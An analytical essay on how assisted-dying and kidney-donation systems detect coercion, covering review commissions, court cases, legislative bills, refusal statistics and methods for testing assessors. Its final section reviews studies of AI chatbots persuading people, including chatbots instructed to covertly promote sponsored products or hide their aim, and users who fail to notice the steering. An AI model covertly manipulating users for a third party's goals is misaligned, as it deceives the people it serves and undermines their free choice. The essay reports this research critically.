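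Belgium has one national commission of 16 members, including doctors, lawyers and people who work with incurably ill patients. Doctors must report each case within four working days. The commission needs a two-thirds majority to refer a case to prosecutors, and has very rarely done so.

Both countries rely on doctors to report their own cases. In a 2010 study, Tinne Smets and colleagues estimated that doctors in Flanders had reported only about half of the euthanasia deaths there in 2007. In many of the unreported cases, the doctor did not regard the act as euthanasia. Reporting may have improved since then, but a review committee can examine only the deaths that doctors report. This is less of a problem where cases need approval in advance and the doctor needs a permit to obtain the drug.

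### Mortier v. Belgium

Tom Mortier's mother had suffered from depression for about 40 years. In September 2011 she asked Wim Distelmans, a cancer specialist, about euthanasia. She gave €2,500 to an association he led, which promotes better care and choice at the end of life. He ended her life on 19 April 2012, and her son learned of it the next day. The national commission that reviews euthanasia, which Distelmans co-chaired, later examined the case and found that he had met the legal conditions.

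Distelmans could sit on that review because the commission worked anonymously. Doctors submitted a form in two parts. The first contained the names and stayed sealed unless members had doubts and voted to open it. The second described the case, and the commission normally read only that part. The other members therefore could not know that their co-chair had performed the euthanasia. A member who recognised his own case was supposed to keep quiet during the discussion but did not leave the room, because leaving would have revealed whose case it was.

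In October 2022 the European Court of Human Rights held that Belgium had breached its duty under the right to life to examine the death properly. The commission lacked independence because the law let the doctor decide for himself whether to withdraw once he knew the case was his. The criminal investigation that followed the son's complaint also took too long. The court found no breach in the euthanasia law itself or in how the doctors had handled the mother's request.

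The court accepted that a state may rely on review after death, without a permit or a judge's approval beforehand, but it required the reviewers to be independent of the doctor under review. Relying on a member with a connection to the case to stay silent does not ensure that independence. Anonymity was reasonably meant to protect the patient's confidentiality and stop members from favouring or punishing a colleague, but somebody has to know the names to exclude members with a connection. A secretary who takes no part in the decision could open the sealed part of the file and assign the case to other members. Belgium has since moved to end anonymous review.

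A more independent commission would not have learned much more about the mother's state of mind, because its file came from the doctor. Her doctors had urged her to contact her children, but she did not want to, and confidentiality prevented the doctors from contacting them. A son can tell a reviewer things about his mother's life that no form contains, although he may also have a stake in the reviewer's conclusion.

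### Victoria's permit

Victoria requires both prior approval and later review. After the patient's final request, the coordinating doctor must apply to the health department for a permit to prescribe the drug, and the department has three business days to decide. A review board later examines the case and can refer a doctor to the police or the medical regulator.

Officials who grant the permit check that both doctors completed their assessments and that the forms, dates and signatures are in order. They do not meet the patient. They can therefore stop a case in which the second doctor had not done the required training, but they would not detect that a son had coached his father, because the forms would still be in order. A delay of three business days is modest for most patients, but a permit application made on a Friday can take up most of a dying person's last week.

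Victoria's parliament amended the Act in late 2025. The changes mainly make access easier, for instance by shortening the interval between requests to five days and letting doctors raise assisted dying with patients. The permit is still required. Anyone applying the Act should check which changes are in force.

### The bill for England and Wales

The Labour MP Kim Leadbeater introduced a bill in October 2024 to allow assisted dying for adults expected to die within six months. It originally required two doctors and then a High Court judge to approve each request. Supporters presented the judge as a safeguard that few other countries had. In 2025 MPs replaced the judge with a panel of three, made up of a retired judge or senior barrister, a psychiatrist and a social worker. *Assisted dying* (Allerston, 2026), a law firm's interview with two specialists, gives two reasons for the change. The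 courts were already short of judges, and a judge sitting alone has no training in medicine or social work.

The Commons passed that version in June 2025 by 23 votes. In the House of Lords, the list of proposed amendments had reached 130 pages by November, and the bill ran out of time in April 2026. Another Labour MP, Lauren Edwards, introduced a nearly identical bill on 17 June. Under her bill, a commissioner who had been a senior judge would check the documents, appoint the panel members and refer each case to a panel (Mondaq, 2026). The Commons rejected it on 11 September by 286 votes to 270. Opponents had objected, among other things, that vulnerable people might be coerced (Los Angeles Times, *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*).

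#### Could the panel have found hidden pressure?

Alex Ruck Keene, a barrister who specialises in mental capacity law, doubted it. He told Allerston that the panel could not call for evidence. If someone mentioned a safeguarding concern, for example, the panel could not obtain the local authority's reports about the patient. He also thought it unclear what the panel had to do to be "satisfied" that a request met the conditions, and whether this might become a box-ticking exercise.

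The first bill allowed the panel to question the patient, the doctors and other people, and to ask anyone with relevant knowledge for a report, but nobody had to answer. A High Court judge can order a council or a bank to hand over its records, and MPs gave up that power when they replaced the judge with a panel that included a social worker and a psychiatrist. The social worker knows what controlling behaviour in a family looks like, and these two members might well notice more than a judge would when a patient is hiding her fear.

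Suppose a neighbour once told the council that a woman's son was taking her pension. Two doctors see the woman alone, she denies any pressure, and they believe her. A panel that reads the council's file will ask her about the pension, while a panel that has only the doctors' reports probably won't. The power to demand records therefore matters a great deal when a record exists. If the son has only ever threatened her in private, there is no record to demand. The Scottish survey of domestic abuse suggests that a large share of victims may have no file.

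Routine searches would also mean waiting for councils to reply when the patient might have only weeks to live, and many people would resent officials reading about their family before they could die. A panel could limit the search by asking the patient's permission to see safeguarding records. With that permission, most councils would have no reason to withhold them. A refusal would be weak evidence of coercion, because many people who are choosing freely value their privacy, but the panel could ask the patient why they refused.

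The bill also made it a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment, to induce someone into an assisted death by dishonesty, coercion or pressure. Allerston objects that the bill did not define "pressure", and fears that families would become afraid to discuss assisted dying. The offence might deter some relatives from applying pressure. But a daughter who had said something careless about the cost of care would also have a strong reason to tell the panel nothing.

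Finding enough panel members might also have been difficult, because every panel needed a psychiatrist and the Royal College of Psychiatrists had serious concerns about the bill. If few psychiatrists had volunteered, patients would have waited longer, or the same small group would have sat on most cases.

Ruck Keene suggested that the panel should record why each person wanted to die, without judging the reason. A panel can learn little about a health service from one request that mentions poor pain relief. Forty such requests from one county would give the health service grounds to investigate, and it might then fix the problem before it led other patients to ask to die.

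## Judging whether the checks work

Canadian practitioners resolved 22,535 MAID requests in 2024 and found 1,327 of them ineligible. In 45 of the ineligible cases, or 0.2% of all resolved requests, the assessor recorded that the request was not voluntary.

The count leaves some cases out. Health Canada explains that a practitioner may stop assessing once a person fails one criterion. If a man's illness is curable, the practitioner doesn't have to find out whether his son was also pressuring him. Many practitioners do not report requests that they turn away before a formal assessment. If a doctor notices that a wife answers every question for her husband and suggests that the couple think again, the case may never be counted. Some pressured people presumably withdraw or die before anyone reaches a finding.

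The 45 may also include people whom nobody pressured. The reporting form has a single question on whether the person made a voluntary request that did not result from external pressure. An assessor could answer "no" because the patient was confused and had made no real request.

Assessors recorded an involuntary request more often in Track 2 cases (9 of 1,233, or 0.7%) than in Track 1 cases (21 of 20,399, or 0.1%). In another 15 cases, they had not yet decided which track applied. Track 2 patients may face more pressure because many have depended on relatives for years, or assessors may find more of it in Track 2 because they have at least 90 days to look.

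### Counts from New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand's law requires practitioners to stop the process if they suspect pressure. According to the Ministry of Health's *Assisted Dying Service* (2026), practitioners identified no such case among the 1,289 applications active in the year to March 2026. First assessors found 165 of 1,106 applications ineligible, and second assessors found 17 of 832 ineligible. The ministry's table of reasons for ineligibility does not include pressure, which is also not on its list of eligibility criteria.

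If New Zealand's assessors recorded pressure at the Canadian rate, they would find two or three cases in an average year and, by chance, none in about one year in 13. A single year with no cases is therefore weak evidence that the two countries' rates differ.

Western Australia does list voluntariness as a criterion. The Voluntary Assisted Dying Board's *Voluntary Assisted Dying in Western Australia Annual Report 2024 25* covers 878 first assessments. Doctors found the person ineligible in 106 of them. In one of the 878, the doctor did not find that the person was acting voluntarily and without coercion.

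New South Wales removes one cause of undercounting by requiring assessors to decide every criterion, even after the person has failed one. The NSW Voluntary Assisted Dying Board's *Annual Report* (2025) says that first assessors found 175 of 2,146 patients ineligible in the year to June 2025, and second assessors 35 of 1,806. In 13 of these cases (nine at the first assessment and four at the second), the assessor could not confirm that the patient was acting free of pressure or duress. The board attributes this to loss of capacity, which left the patients unable to discuss whether they were under pressure. Counting these 13 as coercion cases would therefore be a mistake, and the same may be true of some of Canada's 45.

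### Why a refusal rate cannot settle the matter

The number of requests a check refuses depends on three things: how many requests are pressured, what share of those the check catches (its sensitivity), and how often it wrongly refuses a free request (its false-alarm rate):

refusals = pressured requests × sensitivity + free requests × false-alarm rate

The table shows three invented situations, each with 10,000 requests. The false-alarm rate is 0.1% in the first two and 0.5% in the third. An annual report gives only the total on the left.

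| Situation | Pressured requests refused | Free requests refused | Total refused | Pressured requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% are pressured, and the check catches a fifth of them | 40 | 10 | 50 | 160 |
| 0.4% are pressured, and the check catches all of them | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| None are pressured | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A health minister would see 50 refusals in each case. In the first, 160 people under pressure have received approval to die. In the second, the check is working almost perfectly, and in the third, every refusal is a mistake. The British regulator and the German commissions almost never refuse, which is just as ambiguous.

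A change in the rate is no easier to interpret. If a province retrains its assessors and refusals for pressure double, the assessors may be catching more pressured patients or turning away more free ones. Because there are far more free requests than pressured ones, a small rise in the false-alarm rate can add many refusals. If that rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, assessors in the first situation would refuse 98 free requests along with the 40 pressured ones. Setting assessors a target for refusals would therefore be a mistake, because they could meet it without catching any more cases of pressure.

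### Two readings of "no evidence of coercion"

"No evidence of coercion" can mean either that people looked where they would probably have found coercion and found none, or that nobody had a good way of finding it. Supporters of assisted dying tend to interpret it the first way and opponents the second.

The Medical Republic's *VAD delivers, but access gaps put pressure on care* (2026) reports that Go Gentle Australia, which campaigns for assisted dying, judged the Australian schemes safe after reviewing public data from oversight bodies. Such data can show whether doctors followed the procedure, but they include pressure on patients only where assessors noticed it. Supporters therefore need other arguments to show that the schemes detect pressure reliably.

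There are good reasons to expect that some of the pressure assessors miss would come to light. Many other people see a dying patient. In New Zealand about 80% of applicants were receiving palliative care when they applied, and in New South Wales about 88% of patients were receiving it at their first assessment. A nurse who visits every week has more chances than any assessor to notice a son bullying the patient. Relatives also disagree with each other, and a daughter who thinks her brother talked their mother into dying has a strong reason to complain. Canada had recorded 76,475 MAID deaths by the end of 2024. If 2% of those people had acted under pressure, there would be about 1,500 such cases, and many of those people would have had a relative or friend who might have spoken up. In New Zealand, the police and the medical and nursing councils received no complaints about assisted dying in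 the latest year.

A son who wants his mother's house gains little by pressing her to die if doctors expect her to live only a few weeks. A short life expectancy is less reassuring when the motive is exhaustion, as some reviewers feared it was in the case of Mrs B, because a few weeks is a long time to nurse someone day and night.

The opposing case starts from how common mistreatment of older people is. The Australian Institute of Family Studies' *National Elder Abuse Prevalence Study* (2021) surveyed 7,000 people aged 65 and over living in the community. About 15% reported some form of abuse in the previous year, most often psychological, and about 2% reported financial abuse. Western Australia's doctors carried out first assessments on 851 people in 2024–25 and recorded a problem with voluntariness once. If those people resembled the ones in the survey, well over 100 had recently experienced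 some form of abuse, including about 18 who had experienced financial abuse.

Abuse at home does not prove that anyone pressured the person to seek an assisted death. A nephew who lives on his aunt's pension may want her alive, because the pension stops when she dies. But an assessor who learned of the abuse would want to examine the request more closely, and the figures show little sign of closer examination. A Western Australian doctor doing a first assessment may refer the question of voluntariness to another practitioner. According to the Voluntary Assisted Dying Board, doctors made six referrals that year, all about the patient's illness. Either none of the 851 raised a serious doubt, or the doctors resolved every doubt themselves, or they did not look hard enough to have doubts.

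Opponents also point out that most assessors are strangers to the patient. Since 2021, 90.8% of patients in Western Australia had no previous relationship with the doctor who did their first assessment. *Western Australia*, a briefing by opponents of the law, argues that this makes coercion easier to miss. However, a stranger also has no already formed opinion of the family.

The supporters' reading is more convincing for patients who are close to death and have nurses coming to the house than for someone with years to live who depends on one relative for money and care. That relative has more to gain, and there may be no visitor to notice any pressure. The abuse survey is a reason to doubt that assessors hear about everything relevant, though it does not show that people are dying under pressure.

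### Whether donors regret it

Living donors, unlike people who have had an assisted death, can say afterwards whether they would do it again. For *Emotional and Financial Experiences of Kidney Donors over the Past 50 Years* (2015), Cheryl Jacobs and colleagues sent questionnaires to 6,909 people who had given a kidney at three American transplant centres between 1963 and 2005. The 2,455 who replied had donated an average of 17 years earlier. Of these, 95% rated the experience as good to excellent, and about 9% reported at least one bad outcome, such as regret or discomfort about the decision, money problems or psychological difficulties.

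*Long-Term Follow-up of Living Kidney Donors* (1999) reports a University of Minnesota survey sent to 979 donors. About 60% replied, and 4% of those regretted donating.

These results are reassuring about donation in general, because one would expect more bitterness if hospitals had often sent unwilling people to surgery. But nearly two-thirds of the people Jacobs and colleagues wrote to did not reply, and a donor who feels that her family used her may not want to fill in a hospital's questionnaire.

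Regret is also a poor measure of pressure, because it depends so much on how things turned out. In the study by Jacobs and colleagues, the only factor that predicted the bad outcomes as a group was failure of the transplanted kidney. In Minnesota, donors whose recipient died within a year were more likely to say they would not donate again. A woman who gave freely may regret it because her brother died anyway, and a study of regret would count her as a possible failure of the check. The same study would count the man whose father threatened him with dismissal and eviction as a success if, years later, he is glad he donated because his sister is alive and he has kept his job.

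People also tend to accept what they cannot undo. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert let photography students keep one of two prints they had made. Students who could not swap their print later ended up liking it more than those who could. A kidney donor has much stronger reasons than these students to decide that she did the right thing, so regret can be rare even if donors were under a fair amount of pressure at the time. Researchers would learn more by asking donors who first suggested donating, what they expected to happen if they refused, and whether they ever tried to stop.

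In assisted dying, the nearest equivalent is what relatives say. Western Australia's Voluntary Assisted Dying Board publishes their comments, which mostly thank the staff or complain of delays and obstruction. A relative who had pushed for the death might well be just as grateful. In one published comment, a friend recalls spending much of their discussion persuading the patient, who was set on suicide, that assisted dying would be much better for the family. The friend may have spared everyone something worse, but an assessor would have wanted to know about those conversations. The board printed the comment as an example of relief from distress.

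### Reported and unreported euthanasia in Flanders

Official files contain only what doctors choose to report. Researchers in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, get round this by drawing a random sample of death certificates and sending each certifying doctor an anonymous questionnaire. The questions cover which drug the doctor gave, with what intention, and whether the patient had asked to die. The researchers then decide from the answers whether the death was euthanasia, whatever the doctor called it.

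Tinne Smets and colleagues, who found that doctors had reported only about half of the euthanasia deaths in 2007, used this method on a sample of 6,927 deaths. Doctors answered for 58% of them. The reported and unreported cases differed sharply:

| How the doctor handled the case, Flanders 2007 | Reported cases | Unreported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted another doctor | 97.5% | 54.6% |
| Had only an oral request | 17.6% | 87.7% |
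| Left it to a nurse to give the drug | 0% | 41.3% |

Belgian doctors obtained a second opinion in nearly all reported cases, but in only about 77% of reported and unreported cases combined. A second opinion could not catch pressure on patients when doctors never obtained one, and these were mostly unreported cases that no reviewer saw.

The comparison is old, and practice has changed since. Sigrid Dierickx and colleagues found in *Drugs Used for Euthanasia* (2018) that doctors used the recommended drugs in about two-thirds of cases in 2013, up from just over half in 2007. Doctors reported most of the cases in which they used these drugs, but few of the others. In those other cases they typically gave opioids or sedatives, which they often regarded as treating symptoms, not as euthanasia.

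The Flemish studies can show how often doctors use a safeguard, but not how often patients are pressured, since a patient whose doctor consulted nobody may have chosen freely. How often a safeguard is used limits what it can achieve. If a second opinion catches half of the pressured requests it covers but takes place in only 77% of cases, it will catch about 39% of all pressured requests, and fewer if pressured requests are less likely than others to get one.

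### Tests that would measure sensitivity

Sensitivity is hard to measure because nobody knows which real requests are pressured. A tester can deal with this by creating cases where the answer is known, comparing the judgments of two independent assessors, or asking people again when they have less reason to hide the truth.

#### Actors presenting as pressured patients

One way to test whether an assessor detects pressure is to send actors posing as patients, without telling the assessor which of that month's patients are actors. One actor plays a patient whose daughter is pressing her to ask for an assisted death. Others play patients under no pressure, so that the test also measures false alarms.

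Saul Weiner and colleagues used this method on ordinary medical care in *Contextual Errors and Failures in Individualizing Patient Care* (2010), sending actors to 111 American doctors for 399 visits. In some visits the actor hinted at a problem in the patient's life that should have changed the treatment, such as trouble paying for a drug. The doctors followed up 51% of those hints, compared with 63% of hints about a medical complication. When the complication was in the patient's life, they planned the right care in only 22% of visits.

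The doctors in the study were not looking for pressure and had the usual short appointments, so an assessor with an hour and a duty to ask about voluntariness should do better. But the study shows that experienced doctors often miss hints about a patient's life, and that a test with actors can measure how often. Neither side in the Westminster dispute over detection cited such a test of assisted dying assessors.

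An actor posing as a pressured patient would need a convincing medical file, and the organisers would have to stop the process before anyone issued a prescription. Assessors could agree in advance to one or two unannounced visits a year, which would be fairer than deceiving them without warning. It would be easiest to start with remote assessments. Sixty visits would give a usable estimate of how often assessors detect pressure. If they detected it in 30, the true rate would probably lie between about 37% and 63%.

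The result depends heavily on the script, because coercion is easy to detect if the actor bursts into tears and almost impossible to detect if she denies everything. Organisers should use several scripts of increasing difficulty. In one, the patient reveals the threat as soon as she is alone with the assessor. In another, she reveals it only if asked what would happen at home if she changed her mind. The results would show trainers which questions work. They would not give a single sensitivity for real patients, since nobody knows how many of them behave as each script describes.

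#### A second assessor who doesn't know the first finding

A programme could pick requests at random and have a second assessor, who doesn't know the first assessor's finding, interview each person alone. The sample would need to include people the first assessor refused as well as those she approved.

Suppose the two assessors each see the same 1,000 people. The first finds pressure in 12 and the second in 10, and 6 people are on both lists. The first assessor found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that her sensitivity is 60%. If her 12 are 60% of the total, there were about 20 pressured people. Together the assessors found 16, which leaves about four whom neither found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

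The method assumes that if one assessor misses a person, the other is no less likely to catch them. But two assessors tend to miss the same people, so the estimate will be too optimistic. The method also assumes that neither assessor raises false alarms. At the rate Canadian assessors record, each assessor would make about two findings in 1,000 requests, far too few to compare. The test would need many more people, or a second interview thorough enough to find cases that ordinary assessments miss.

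Existing second opinions are not a substitute for testing whether the checks work. In New Zealand and Australia, the second assessor sees only people the first has approved, and knows that they were approved. Disagreements between consultants in the Dutch psychiatric cases were mostly about competence and treatment, and Ontario's reviewers never meet the patient.

#### Interviewing donors again

Donors are the easiest group to interview again, because they survive. An interviewer from outside the hospital could see a random sample of them after approval but before surgery, and promise not to tell their families anything. A donor who described a threat could still withdraw under the general statement of unsuitability, but fear might keep some donors from mentioning threats.

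An interview a year or two after surgery has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The donor may have moved out of her father's house and have less to fear, but she can no longer back out, and she has had time to come to terms with the donation. A programme that could afford both interviews would learn something from the differences between her answers.

Surveys that ask past donors whether they felt pressured only partly test whether the checks work. They recorded how donors remembered feeling, which does not establish that an assessor missed a threat. To measure the checks' sensitivity, researchers would have to compare each donor's later account with the assessor's original report.

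### What it means to find no cases

Suppose an interviewer sees 300 approved donors again and finds none under pressure. The true rate among all approved donors could still be above zero, because a sample of 300 can miss rare cases.

If a random sample of n people contains no cases, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives almost exactly 3 ÷ n when n is large. So if no cases are found, the upper limit on the rate is about 3% after 100 interviews, 1% after 300 and 0.3% after 1,000.

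The limit of about 1% assumes that the second interview catches every pressured donor. If it catches only half, a true rate of 2% would look like 1%, so the limit doubles to about 2%. Nobody knows what share it catches, so the tester should state a limit for several plausible shares, or first try the interview on actors.

A sample of this size could do much to distinguish the first two situations in the table of refusals. In the first, 160 of the 9,950 approved requests (1.6%) were pressured, and in the second, none were. In the first situation, 300 re-interviews that detected every pressured case would find about five, and the chance of finding none would be under 1%. If the interviews caught only half of the pressured cases, the chance of finding none would rise to about 9%, and the tester would need about 600 interviews to bring it back below 1%. Britain approves about 1,100 living donations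 a year, so 300 is a little over a quarter of a year's donors.

If the interviewer finds three cases in 300, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. The three cases might be more useful than the estimate, because the hospital could look up what its own assessor asked each of those donors.

The rule of three also requires the right sample. New Zealand's 1,289 applications with no suspected pressure would give an upper limit of about 0.2% on how often practitioners there identify pressure, but no limit on how often it exists. The people interviewed must be a random sample of those approved. If the interviewer approaches 400 donors and 100 decline, finding no pressure among the other 300 gives no information about those 100. If eight of the 100 had been under pressure, the rate among all 400 would be 2%, twice the 1% limit that the rule gives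 for 300 interviews.

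## What changes when an AI system obtains the agreement

Doctors and legislators designed the checks in the previous sections to guard against pressure from other people, such as a threatening father, an exhausted husband or a surgeon who wants a transplant to go ahead. People now also discuss serious decisions with AI chatbots. Suppose a woman's brother needs a kidney, and she talks to a chatbot about it every evening for a month before she rings the hospital. No relative has asked her to donate. A company may have instructed the chatbot to encourage her, or the chatbot may simply have agreed with whatever she was inclined to do.

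A chatbot cannot evict her, so coercion is unlikely unless somebody uses the system to pass on a threat. Manipulation is the greater worry. An assessor who applies the usual checks to her relies on five assumptions:

- The persuader is one person with limited time.
- Influence fades, so asking again will expose it.
- The woman can tell that something has pressured her.
- Pressure leaves signs in a relationship.
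- The persuader has not influenced the assessor.

None of the studies below tested a voluntariness assessment on people whom an AI system had persuaded. They measured opinions, purchases and small donations, or searched records of ordinary conversations. They therefore test the assumptions behind these assessments, and test the assessments themselves only indirectly.

### A persuader with unlimited time

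A relative who pressures a donor gets tired, has other things to do and can argue with only a few people at once. An AI system has none of these limits, and its written arguments may be more effective than those of experts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with participants who had chatted to an AI system about something neutral.

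| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters had ample opportunity and incentive to do well. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

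In the fourth experiment, which used real money, participants could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity competed with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. An earlier version of the paper reported nearly three times as much.

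Speed seems to explain most of the AI systems' advantage in the policy experiments. The systems averaged 294 words a message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the systems to human speed and message length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in each conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12.

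A donor advocate who has an hour to explain the risks may struggle to counterbalance a month of conversations with an AI system. One system can also talk to thousands of possible donors. Unlike a father's threat to one son, a bad instruction in a popular chatbot could affect everyone who asks it about donating.

### How long the influence lasts

The best-known evidence of lasting change comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. People who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

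Later results are less uniform. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes two experiments run in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Conversations with a chatbot again reduced belief immediately. One to two months later, belief in different conspiracy theories was lower in some analyses but not in others.

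The effect on political opinions fades considerably. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 issues. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, five to ten months, before measuring the effects again. The average effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the canvassers nor the AI system detectably affected whether people made a new donation about four and a half months later. A kidney donor persuaded in the same way might lose her enthusiasm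 by the time she recovers from surgery.

A 15-day wait like Oregon's would probably leave at least a third of the effect, since about a third remained after a month. Canada's 90-day wait should remove more of it. Asking again might work better here than against the father's threat, which does not fade. But participants had no further persuasive conversations as part of the study. The woman whose brother needs a kidney can return to her chatbot every evening of a 15-day wait, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

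### Whether people notice

A private interview works best for someone who knows about a threat and needs to be alone to mention it. A person steered by a chatbot may have nothing to report because she hasn't noticed the steering.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of eBooks to choose a book to keep. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Among participants who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. Among those who used a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, but only 22.3% of them all reported any bias.

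Warning participants and labelling the sponsored books did not help much. Of these participants, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, and the drop was too small to rule out chance. A chatbot instructed to hide its aim got fewer users to choose one (40.7%), but only 14.6% of its users noticed any bias.

Afterwards participants could exchange their book for a dollar. About a third kept the book, and when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuading chatbot. Most people who had wanted the book still wanted it. Perhaps the chatbot had led them to books they really liked, or perhaps people are slow to give up a choice they have made. With only about a dollar at stake, they had little reason to think hard about which was true.

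Participants in the 2026 persuasion study were no better at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied.

"Is anyone putting pressure on you?" is therefore a poor question for the woman with the chatbot. "How did the idea first come up?" is better, because she has no reason to protect the chatbot and may describe the conversations openly. The general statement of unsuitability won't help her, since it is meant for donors who want to refuse but are afraid to.

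### Signs in the relationship

To detect pressure, assessors look for a companion who answers every question, a missing passport, or financial dependence on someone. A chatbot produces none of these signs, although people can come to depend on one in other ways.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They rated how far each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, hand the user's moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it take over personal decisions. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

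Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day at a hypothetical 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health and wellbeing, compared with under 1% of those about software.

These figures measure risk. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% came within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a model's "moderate" would count as agreeing with a person's "mild".

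Users mostly asked for the chatbot's verdict and accepted it, seldom arguing. Some sent partners or relatives messages the chatbot had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Yet in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe risks received more approval than average.

An assessor looking for fear could therefore meet someone who seems content. In a month-long trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that chatbots designed to seek a relationship lifted people's mood during conversations more than chatbots designed to avoid one. The benefit shrank with repetition, and people's wellbeing did not improve in the long run. Signs of an AI system's influence may instead appear in how someone treats other people. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites experiments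 in which flattering advice from AI systems made people less inclined to act considerately towards others.

If a chatbot only agrees with its user, whether the user's decision counts as voluntary depends on whether an influence has to be intentional to undermine voluntariness. Appelbaum and colleagues would probably treat the woman's offer as voluntary, while Braun and colleagues could count the chatbot's influence against it.

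### Whether the assessor is untouched

A father who threatens his son can usually influence the assessor only through what the son says, but an AI system may influence the assessor through the letter explaining why a prospective donor wants to donate, if it drafted that letter.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 669 writers received an AI-written paragraph expressing their political opinion. Such paragraphs can make a writer's opinion seem more extreme. Without a warning, writers edited the paragraph 23.1% of the time and preferred it to their own writing 57.8% of the time. Specific warnings about the distortion did not reliably change either figure.

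A donor could likewise sign a letter that sounds much more certain than she is, and honestly say that it expresses her views. An assessor who reads it before interviewing her begins with too strong an impression of her certainty. If two assessors read the same letter, or use the same model to summarise their interviews, they are more likely to make the same mistake.

Knowing a subject well may not offer much protection. In the 2026 persuasion study, the AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 points among those who knew less. But those participants were talking to the system, and an assessor who interviews the woman directly and writes her own notes has much less contact with it. This assumption is therefore the easiest of the five for a hospital to preserve.

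### Reasons to expect less influence on real decisions

Average effects are modest. A shift of 13 points out of 100 leaves many people on the side where they began, and most of the shift fades within months. But some people can change much more than the average. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders.

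Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that giving models details about each participant increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points. That result may not apply to a woman who has talked to a chatbot about her brother every evening for a month, because the chatbot would have far more information about her than those models had about the participants.

Agreeing to an operation is also very different from answering a policy survey. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and found the weakest effects in health, where participants chose between two invented food supplements. When the researchers gave the model a hidden goal but did not tell it to manipulate, it was less likely than on-screen information cards to strengthen the view participants already leaned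 towards. The model may have been unusually cautious about health, or the cards, which included supposed user reviews, may have been unusually convincing.

Outside the laboratory, people act on chatbots' advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 British adults. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the share was 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. The advice did not improve participants' wellbeing. Some of them had probably meant to do the same thing anyway, and following advice is not a sign of pressure, but the trial makes it harder to argue that people ignore chatbots when a decision matters.

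### True reasons and false ones

Persuading someone with true reasons does not make their agreement less voluntary. To find out why chatbots reduce conspiracy beliefs, *Just the Facts* (2026) removed one possible cause at a time. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without facts or arguments. If a chatbot correctly tells the woman how small the risk of dying from the operation is, and she then decides to donate, it has helped her give informed consent.

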